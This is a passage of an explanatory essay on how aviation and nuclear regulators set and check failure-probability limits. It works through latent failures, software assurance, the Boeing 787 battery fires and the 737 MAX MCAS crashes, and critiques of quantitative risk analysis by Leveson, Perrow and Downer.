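For others, regulators gave up on probability because they could not estimate it. So many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define scenarios for testing escape slides and emergency lights against the limits, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. Similarly, manufacturers could rarely show that a flight control jam was extremely improbable, so the new rule makes them assume that one happens and show that the aircraft can still land. Any further failures that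 would prevent a safe landing after the jam must have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000. Reactor licensing treats the large pipe break in much the same way. For jams just before touchdown, when the crew has no time to recover, the manufacturer must instead reduce the risk as far as practical.

### Why software has no failure rate

The three elevator computers could also stop together because they run the same program. Two copies of a hardware part usually wear out or break at different times. But a mistake in a program is present in every copy, so three computers that receive the same unusual input may all make the same error at once.

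A failure rate for the mistake would be hard to define and harder to measure. The program works correctly until the triggering conditions occur, so its failure rate depends on how often the aircraft meets conditions that nobody has identified. To show with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, the manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of representative operation without a failure. If the manufacturer corrected the program, it would be unclear whether the count should start again.

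Testing every possible case is also impractical. A program with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems. In 1998 an advisory group warned that methods designed for simpler systems might not adequately cover highly integrated electronics and software.

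Regulators therefore judge how the manufacturer developed the software, an approach called development assurance. The manufacturer writes down what the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the finished software meets them. The worse the consequences of an error, the more rigorous this work must be. The usual standard for software, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. The elevator program would be level A and the entertainment screen program level E.

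This is more honest than inventing a rate, but it leaves software errors out of the arithmetic. The 10⁻¹² figure for the elevator computers counts only hardware faults, so a reader who takes it as the chance of losing all three is assuming that the software is perfect. Level A work makes serious mistakes less likely but does not measure how likely they still are. It also gives limited protection against a wrong requirement, because the programmers may implement it exactly. Designers can reduce their dependence on one program by giving the backup different software, or by making sure that an error in one system cannot spread to others.

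### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation for the three computers assumed that all of them were working at take-off. That is reasonable if the aircraft alerts the crew when a computer fails, but some faults give no sign. Aviation engineers call these latent failures. Backups are especially prone to them because nobody notices that a backup is broken until they need it.

In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with a contaminated valve in the system that controls the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for the new rule, nobody had detected the contamination. The contamination and a later short circuit together caused a reverser to deploy in flight, and the crash killed 223 people.

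To calculate the risk of such a pair, an analyst needs to know how long the hidden fault can last. Suppose it occurs at a rate λ₁, mechanics check for it every T hours, and a second fault with rate λ₂ then causes a catastrophe. The hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time between checks, so on average it is present for half the interval:

catastrophes per hour ≈ λ₁ × (T ÷ 2) × λ₂

If the hidden fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the second fault at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the check comes every 1,000 hours, the result is:

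10⁻⁵ × 500 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The design fails. The FAA allows some latitude because failure rates are imprecise, and may accept a result up to three times the limit, but this is five times. With a check every 100 hours, it becomes:

10⁻⁵ × 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That passes, although the parts are no more reliable than before. An automatic monitor that tests for the hidden fault before every five-hour flight would reduce the figure to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Where such monitors are practical, the FAA prefers them to periodic checks.

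The checks in a safety analysis protect people only if mechanics carry them out, so the 2024 rule requires manufacturers to list the necessary checks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261 as an example of why this matters. The plane crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw mechanism that adjusted the tail wore excessively from insufficient lubrication and failed.

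### One fault away from a catastrophe

Even when the average risk is acceptable, some aircraft may be in much more danger than others. In the example with a check every 100 hours, the average is low because only about one aircraft in 2,000 has the hidden fault at any time. On that aircraft, the only remaining protection is a part that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so its passengers face a risk 1,000 times the limit.

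The rule of August 2024 addresses this. It applies when two failures together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

- It is impractical to add further protection.
- Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining failures that would complete the catastrophe have a combined rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

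The first requirement reflects the FAA's response to the Lauda Air crash. The agency ordered a third lock on the thrust reversers, so a catastrophe then required three failures instead of two.

The 10⁻⁹ limit still applies, so a design cannot use the full allowance of both other requirements. Together they would permit 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the limit. If the hidden failure has a probability of one in 1,000, the second failure must occur no more often than about 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the second failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure can have a probability of at most one in 10,000.

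In its worked example for the new test, the FAA multiplies the hidden fault's rate by the whole interval between checks rather than half of it. With a check every 100 hours, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 100, or one in 1,000, so the design just passes, provided that a third layer of protection is impractical. With a check every 1,000 hours, the probability is one in 100, ten times the limit.

The same worked example includes a design that the older test would have allowed. A hidden fault with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, and the second fault has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The probability of both faults on a 2.5-hour flight is only 10⁻⁹, but the design now fails because the hidden fault alone has a probability of four in 1,000.

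A broader requirement covers any hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers must eliminate it where practical or, failing that, minimize the time it can stay hidden. The FAA first proposed a limit of one in 1,000 here too. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if a catastrophe needed three or four more failures, and the FAA moved the figure into its guidance. The FAA also exempted systems that meet the hazardous and catastrophic limits even when the analyst assumes the hidden failure has already happened.

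The rule changes little in practice. European regulators adopted similar requirements in January 2020, and manufacturers that sell in both markets already had to meet them, so the FAA expects almost no extra cost. The rule does not apply to designs already in service unless a manufacturer changes one significantly enough. An expert group had recommended the rule in 2010, 19 years after the Lauda Air crash.

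### A criterion for designs

The 10⁻⁹ limit is a criterion for judging a design by analysis. A manufacturer shows that a design meets it by calculating from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how the parts interact, and the FAA reviews this work. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations" and are only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", meaning those that an analyst can reasonably treat with failure statistics. The analysis excludes sabotage and pilot errors unrelated to a failure.

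The failure rates describe parts in the middle of their lives, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The manufacturer must therefore make sure that airlines replace ageing parts in time. If critical data or assumptions cannot be validated, the FAA wants a more conservative analysis or design, or a demonstration that the conclusion does not depend on them.

That last demonstration matters most for new technology, where engineers have little experience to check an assumption against. If the assumption is wrong, the calculated failure rate can be well below the limit while the real system fails often, as happened with the Boeing 787's battery.

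## The Boeing 787 battery and the 737 MAX: two safety assessments that were wrong

Before the 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent gas about once in 10 million flight hours. By mid-January 2013 this had happened on two aircraft, though the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases the engineers' arithmetic was mostly sound, but it rested on a false assumption about how a failure would develop.

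### Two battery failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, after the passengers had left a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, cleaners found smoke in the cabin. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and saw two small flames on the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. One firefighter suffered minor injuries. The airline had owned the aircraft for less than three weeks. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787, the same model of battery as the one in Boston, failed shortly after take-off in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded US 787s that day, and authorities in other countries grounded theirs.

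The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, compared these events with Boeing's estimate in the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). If the estimate was right, the number of ventings to expect in 52,000 hours was:

52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052

For events that arrive at random, the chance of two or more is about half the square of this number:

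0.0052² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 74,000

The rate in service was one event in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but they are strong evidence against the estimate. Suppose an analyst had been 99.9% sure of Boeing's figure and had given the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one in 26,000 hours. After the second event, the analyst should have been about 98% sure of the higher rate.

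### Where the estimate came from

The battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had no service record for the new cells, so it used the record of about 14,000 similar cells it had sold for industrial use, none of which had vented or leaked. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those cells had run continuously for four years, or about 490 million hours in total. With no failures, an analyst could be 95% confident that a cell failed less than about six times in a billion hours. Each 787 has two of these batteries with eight cells each, so the upper limit for the aircraft would be about one cell failure per 10 million flight hours.

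The NTSB objected that nobody had documented whether conditions on aircraft were similar to those in factories. It did not object to the calculation itself, which is common for parts that work under similar conditions. Thousands more years of factory use without a failure would not have shown whether the conditions were similar. Aircraft batteries go through repeated changes in altitude, and this one had to deliver a very large current to start the auxiliary power unit. GS Yuasa's staff acknowledged that the new cells had a somewhat different chemistry but argued that this could change only the effects of a failure, not its likelihood.

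### The failure that the assessment left out

Lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, and the FAA had decided that its existing rules did not cover their dangers. In 2007 it issued nine special requirements for the 787's batteries. One required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

Boeing's engineers classified a battery venting smoke and fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. They concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so they added protection to make overcharging extremely improbable. They listed a short circuit inside a cell as a cause of venting without fire.

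The Boston fire began when a short circuit sent one battery cell into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the chemical reactions that produce more heat. The heat spread until all eight cells had failed. Boeing's engineers had considered whether runaway could spread from cell to cell and decided that it could not.

That decision determined the grade, and so how safe the battery had to be. A short circuit that stayed in one cell was graded hazardous, and the estimate of one in 10 million hours just about met the limit. A short circuit that set the battery on fire was graded catastrophic, so it would have had to be 100 times rarer. It would also have broken the rule against catastrophic single failures. Boeing concluded in its assessment that no single failure of the battery could be catastrophic, which was true only if runaway stayed in one cell.

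### One nail, one battery

The main evidence that runaway would not spread was a test from November 2006. GS Yuasa's engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit it. The cell heated up and released smoke. The neighbouring cells got warmer, but none vented.

The test differed from service conditions in several ways:

- The engineers used a development battery, not the final design.
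- The battery's metal case was not electrically grounded, as it is on the aircraft.
- They ran the test at the temperature of the electronics bay on a typical flight, which Boeing put at 50 to 59°F (10 to 15°C), although the battery was allowed to operate at up to 158°F (70°C).
- They ran it once. The companies said that they had done other nail tests but could not give the investigators any records of them.

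After the fires, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. They grounded two and connected them to the charger, as on the aircraft, and runaway spread in both, even though one was tested at only 86°F (30°C). It did not spread in the third, which was also tested at 86°F but was not grounded. The NTSB tested another ungrounded battery at its maximum temperature, and every cell failed. These are only a few trials, but they suggest that either a realistic installation or a hot battery was enough to reverse the 2006 result.

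Boeing also pointed to a 2009 laboratory accident in which a battery charged too fast and one cell vented without affecting the others. The NTSB gave this no weight because the test was not designed to find out whether runaway would spread.

The draft guidance that Boeing said it was following called for extra conservatism where a critical assumption was weakly supported. But the assessment did not state the assumption, so reviewers had nothing to challenge. Authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf, did much of the reviewing. Neither they nor the FAA's own engineers noticed the omission, and nobody required a test of the final battery with a cell in thermal runaway.

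Boeing replied at an NTSB hearing that it had used "state of the art" testing and that runaway had not spread in any of its tests. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". That may be true of the rest of the aircraft, which the team also reviewed, but the original battery had missed its safety target by a wide margin.

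### A steel box and a duct

Nobody established what caused the short circuit in Boston, because the heat had destroyed the evidence. The NTSB found several possible causes. GS Yuasa's method of flattening the coiled layers inside each cell could leave wrinkles, and welding near open cells produced metal particles that could get inside. Drawing the current needed to start the auxiliary power unit could overheat a joint in a cell without the battery's sensors detecting it. Boeing had also set the battery's temperature limit at 158°F, as for older nickel-cadmium batteries, which was too high for the new cells. The NTSB found that they began to heat themselves at 144°F (62°C).

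Boeing therefore could not simply remove the cause. It changed the charger and the manufacturing process to make a short circuit less likely, and added insulation between the cells to stop runaway from spreading. It also put the whole battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure. If the battery fails badly, a disc in the enclosure bursts and a titanium duct carries the heat and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, about three months after the grounding.

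The enclosure is a bounding remedy, like a reactor's containment, because it limits the harm from a battery failure whatever the cause and however often it happens. Boeing's engineers assumed that every cell had failed and designed the aircraft to survive. The design also assumes that a burning battery cannot do more damage than the enclosure and duct can handle, but engineers can test that on the ground by burning a battery, whereas no practical test could confirm a rate of one in 10 million hours. The FAA had not included an enclosure in its special requirements.

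### What MCAS did

Boeing could enclose the 787's battery in a box because the damage began in one place, whereas the danger in the 737 MAX came from software that could move the aircraft's controls.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s, in March 2017. Its larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A wing loses lift if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

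The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots pulled it up, MCAS could push it down again.

The main account of how Boeing developed MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. It describes three flights on which this happened:

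- On 28 October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta struggled with MCAS until a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, told them to switch off power to the stabilizer. They landed safely.
- The next day, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.
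- On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

The captain of the first flight reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the switches had saved the aircraft, so the next crew did not know. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there. Lion Air's maintenance was also poor. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and the photographs he provided as evidence of the repair showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but the designers of a safety system cannot assume that a sensor will never be faulty.

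### How the hazard got its grade

Whether an MCAS malfunction was catastrophic depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result "catastrophic". From 2015 onwards, Boeing recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing updated the document containing this result six times but, according to the House committee, never gave the result to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

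Boeing graded the malfunction below catastrophic, on the expectation that pilots would deal with it in time. The rules allow this if the expectation is realistic. As with the battery, the arithmetic then followed from the grade. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sensor wrongly reports a high angle once in a million flight hours:

| Grade of the malfunction | Limit per flight hour | Does a design with one sensor pass? |
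| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, with a tenfold margin |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | No, it fails ten times too often |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | No, it fails 1,000 times too often, and a single failure may not cause a catastrophe at all |

Every row uses the same sensor and the same calculation. The mistake was choosing the wrong row, so a better estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have corrected it.

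The choice became harder to defend as the design changed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at lower speeds. A stabilizer produces less force at low speed, so it has to move further to push the nose down by the same amount. But Boeing did not update its hazard table, which still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, to match the certified design. Boeing had also finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the change and did not repeat it.

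A few hours after the managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees had planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact".

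Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed for flying, without unnecessary detail. That is a sensible aim, but the grade relied on pilots recognising a problem within seconds, and leaving MCAS out of the manual made this harder. Indonesia's investigators noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly.

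Boeing staff came close to finding both flaws. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another employee, answering a similar question, wrongly said that MCAS would shut down if the reading was faulty. Later that month an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS commands were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot fighting them could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Boeing decided that repeated commands were no worse than a single one.

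The assumption of a single command may have been as harmful as the assumed reaction time. Having to correct 20 commands, with several alarms sounding, is much harder than solving the problem by correcting one command in four seconds. In the summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

### Fifteen more crashes

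The FAA knew soon after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor and MCAS were involved. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a stabilizer that moves by itself. Boeing began to change the software, and the FAA expected the fix by July 2019. On 3 December the FAA's engineers finished calculating the risk in the meantime.

FAA engineers estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. According to the House committee, the estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, which amounts to one crash every two years. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives the period as 45 years. The engineers also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond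 correctly, within ten seconds according to *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) from the aviation news service AIN.

If every aircraft flew for the full 30 years, the fleet would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years. At 3,000 flight hours a year, 15 crashes are equivalent to:

15 ÷ (144,000 × 3,000) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Over 45 years it would be about 23 times the limit.

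The FAA let the MAX keep flying. This could have seemed reasonable because the agency's estimate implied only about a 2% chance of another crash if about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until the fix. The argument for postponing the Davis-Besse inspection in 2002 had the same form. But 2% is a high chance of losing an airliner full of people to a known defect.

The 2% also depended on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would recover. Fifteen crashes at one failure per 100 crews imply about 1,500 false activations of MCAS, or one in every 96 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes the fleet grew from roughly 240 to 387 aircraft and flew for about 110 aircraft-years, so the FAA should have expected about one more false activation. As far as anyone knows, there was one, which is consistent with the implied rate of sensor faults, but the crew did not recover.

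Of the three crews known to have faced a false activation, two crashed and one recovered with help from a third pilot. If 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, the chance of at least two failures in three would be about 1 in 3,400. Other crews may have recovered without anyone reporting it, so the true failure rate could be lower than two in three, but it was almost certainly much higher than one in 100. If half of crews failed to respond correctly, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have had about two crashes a year.

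In December 2018 the FAA already had two of these three cases, one of them a crash. According to the House committee, it did not have the third, Boeing's simulator result. The FAA would have known that the previous 737 crew had needed a third pilot's advice only if investigators had told it by then, and the committee does not settle whether they had.

FAA administrator Steve Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the decision. In later written answers, he said it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS. An FAA spokesperson said it was clear "from the beginning" that an unsafe condition existed and that the analysis added context, according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019). Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, defended relying on crews by saying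 that "pilots are part of the system", but this defence would be stronger if the agency had checked how well pilots performed in that role.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, the last civil aviation authority to do so.

### Two crashes and no violations

In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, Boeing listed the gaps in its assessment. Its engineers had identified false readings from one sensor but had not analysed them in the failure assessment. They had also judged the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other to be extremely improbable, without testing it in a simulator. Boeing concluded that none of this had violated its procedures or the FAA's rules, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 also found no violations. The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken.

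The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, examined the FAA's review of the MCAS software in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Reuters, the panel found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals, and that Boeing's authorized representatives had worked under "undue pressures".

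The NTSB described a similar problem in its report on the 787 battery, 16 months before Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS. It recommended that Boeing validate the conclusions of its safety assessments, and that the FAA train its engineers to check that manufacturers state and justify their assumptions. But both recommendations were about designs with new technology, and Boeing had planned to present MCAS as an addition to an old system.

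In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail, and to report later changes. The FAA may not delegate the review of critical design features to a manufacturer's employees until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

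These provisions address the MAX more directly than the 787. The FAA could have checked the four-second assumption if Boeing had disclosed the simulator result. The 787 battery assessment did not state its critical assumption, which concerned chemistry and heat rather than human behavior. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen to the other seven cells if one failed.

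## What the two industries assumed could be known about failure

The FAA's reviewers missed the critical assumption about the 787's battery because Boeing had not stated it. Both industries also relied on broader assumptions about how much engineers can know about a failure before it happens. Six of them explain most of the cases so far:

1. Engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Both methods need this, since neither can analyse an accident nobody has listed.
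2. Engineers can limit how far failures depend on each other. The single-failure criterion counts on a healthy spare, and PRA multiplies probabilities.
3. Failure rates come from a design that stays much the same. PRA and aviation's numerical targets need this. A deterministic analysis uses no rates, but someone still has to judge which accidents are credible.
4. Physical limits cap the damage. Deterministic analysis needs this most, because it designs for an upper limit such as the largest pipe.
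5. Nobody attacks the system, or separate rules deal with attackers. PRA needs this, while a deterministic analyst can put an attack on the list.
6. Lesser events give warning, and people act on them. Neither calculation uses this directly, but it is how engineers find their other mistakes.

The cases in the table are familiar except for Germanwings Flight 9525. In March 2015 its co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

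| Case | Failures listed? | Dependence limited? | Rates from a stable design? | Damage capped? | Attack absent or handled apart? | Warnings acted on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed reactor shutdowns, 1969–84 | Yes | No: one defect could disable every safeguard | No: the record was too short | Not tested | No attack | After 15 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No: operators turned off working pumps | No: the leak itself misled them | No: the estimates came from another make of reactor | Yes: the containment held | No attack | No: Davis-Besse, 1977 |
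| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | No: no great earthquake offshore | No: one flood disabled most power supplies | No: 400 years of records | No: the containments leaked | No attack | No: the 2008 estimate of 15.7 m |
| Boeing 787 battery, 2013 | No: heat spread between cells | No: one cell set off seven others | No: the record came from factories | Only after Boeing added a steel box | No attack | Yes: grounded before anyone died |
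| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | No: repeated commands | Not at issue: one sensor was enough | No: crews did worse than assumed | No | No attack | No: the fleet flew on after the first crash |
| Germanwings, 2015 | Yes: pilots had done this before | No: the door shut out the second pilot | Not at issue | No | No: the attacker was in the cockpit | No: a similar crash in Namibia in 2013 |

### What goes on the list

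In most of these accidents, somebody had already thought of the failure that the analysis left out. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned that operators might interfere with the pumps, TEPCO had calculated a 15.7 m flood, and Boeing's engineers had considered the spread of heat between cells and repeated MCAS commands. The organisations dismissed these concerns or put off acting on them, so a more imaginative analyst would not have helped much.

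At the South Texas nuclear plant, by contrast, the failure seems to have surprised everyone. On 18 December 1995 an electrical fault triggered a reactor shutdown, and three of the 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, explain that radiation had made the plant's new design of fuel assembly prone to buckling. The plant had tested the rods after refuelling, but the test timed them only until they began to brake near the bottom. The rods still shut the reactor down safely because the designers had included a margin.

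Wortman and Kee argue that a PRA can only calculate a conditional probability:

P(protection fails | what engineers know today)

To turn this into the actual chance of failure, the analyst would have to know that no undiscovered failure remained, which they say only a clairvoyant could know. They conclude that quantitative risk analysis always makes protection look better than it is, so engineers should compensate with margin and defence in depth.

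Omitting failures lowers a risk estimate, but the total is not always too low, because analysts may overestimate other risks, as Rasmussen's team did when it counted doubtful systems as failed. Kaplan and Garrick also give undiscovered failures a probability, in a row labeled "other". But that estimate is so uncertain that an engineer has nearly as much reason to add margin as if there were no estimate.

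Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on the safety of aircraft and software, raises a different objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that traditional methods treat accidents as chains of component failures, while many modern accidents happen even though every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its leg sensors probably produced a false landing signal when the legs unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

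MCAS partly fits this description, because the sensor was faulty but the software did what Boeing had specified. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with safety-critical software and say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They blame failures in an earlier step, checking that those requirements cover every hazard.

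Leveson proposes that analysts start with the commands that pilots, software and managers can give, and ask when each would be dangerous. For MCAS, they would ask when pushing the nose down is dangerous and what might make the software do it anyway. A false sensor reading is an obvious answer, which they can find without a failure rate. But the method doesn't estimate frequencies, so it cannot show that a design meets a numerical target, and analysts still have to think of the dangerous circumstances themselves.

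She also warns against looking no further than the operator's mistake. In one of her examples, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*, about 16,000 railroad workers died coupling trains over seven years in the late nineteenth century. Managers blamed worker error until the law banned coupling by hand.

### Hidden connections

Reactor analysts estimate what share of failures has a common cause, while the FAA assumes that failures are dependent until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The FAA's approach is safer when nobody has data on the shared cause. Engineers in both industries mostly look for shared parts, locations and maintenance crews, but people's actions can also link failures. At Three Mile Island, a leak led the operators to turn off the pumps that could have replaced the lost water. An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can correct the other,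 and the locked cockpit door on the Germanwings flight removed that protection.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody could find all such connections. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled if a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. If a system was both, he expected small faults to combine into a disaster sooner or later, however well people ran it. Extra safety devices might not help, because they add parts that can interact. At Fukushima, for example, valves that closed automatically to seal the containment also cut off Unit 1's emergency cooling.

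Perrow's theory explains Three Mile Island better than Fukushima or the 737 MAX crashes, where a single flood or sensor failure was enough to cause an accident. It also does not easily explain why airliners, which are complex and tightly coupled, rarely crash. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the theory as complementary to research on "high reliability organisations", groups that run dangerous systems with very few accidents.

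### Learning from crashes

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that aviation's safety record should make people doubt the safety of other technologies that claim similar reliability, because aviation's practices do not transfer easily.

Downer summarises the argument in an article about the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 (*What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*). To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that capture whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate events ten times rarer. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, even a tiny error in their understanding matters. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", because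 the experts had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs and because it is rational to expect such accidents.

So calculation alone cannot explain why airliners are so reliable. Downer argues that they became reliable because manufacturers calculated what they could, then spent decades investigating failures and fixing what they found. They also kept designs stable and delayed or gave up attractive new materials and layouts, so that lessons from old aircraft still applied to new ones. To illustrate the improvement, Downer's *Book Review* of a study of airline safety notes that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, and that the same rate per mile would now mean more than 7,000 a year.

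The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) supports part of this account, reporting that designers study delays, maintenance problems and accidents involving earlier models, and that the FAA often adds special conditions when service experience or new technology warrants them. Downer adds that regulators can never define precisely what counts as a light modification, so they rely heavily on the manufacturer's judgment. Boeing's plan to present MCAS as an extension of speed trim shows how a company can abuse this reliance.

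### Why reactors cannot do the same

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) argues that reactors have run for too few years, across too many designs, to prove their reliability through operating experience. Its main example is Westinghouse's AP1000, which the company claims has a core melt frequency of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. To be 95% confident of that figure from experience alone, engineers would need about 7 million reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take a fleet of 400 reactors about 18,000 years.

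Safety claims for airliners are much easier to check. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 30 million hours, and a single year without a catastrophic system failure is enough to support the old British limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures combined. This is partly because there are 25 times as many aircraft as reactors, but mostly because the AP1000's claim is about 700 times stricter per machine per year. If Westinghouse claimed only 10⁻⁴ a year, 400 reactors could support the figure with 75 years free of failures.

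The AP1000 also gives up some of the experience engineers have with reactors. In an emergency, water drains from a tank in the roof onto the steel containment and evaporates, which draws cool air through the building. This needs no outside electricity and can work for about 72 hours under ideal conditions. It would have been valuable at Fukushima, but engineers have decades of experience with pumps and little with this system.

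Downer and Ramana go further and argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable for the same reason that we cannot know their reliability. Engineers use the same knowledge to design a reactor and to predict how it will fail, so a gap in that knowledge affects both. This does not quite follow, because safety margins can protect against failures nobody has foreseen. The containment at Three Mile Island survived a hydrogen fire that its designers had not planned for. Gaps in engineers' knowledge are a good reason to distrust a figure of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, but they do not show how much higher the true figure is.

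The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) cites an estimate, based on the historical record, of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. The French manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damaging accident in 1.6 million years for its new EPR reactor, a rate about 500 times lower. This comparison is a little unfair, because new designs may be safer than the old ones in the record. The historical rate is only about seven times higher than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years. It is therefore much better evidence against the newest claims than against PRA in general.

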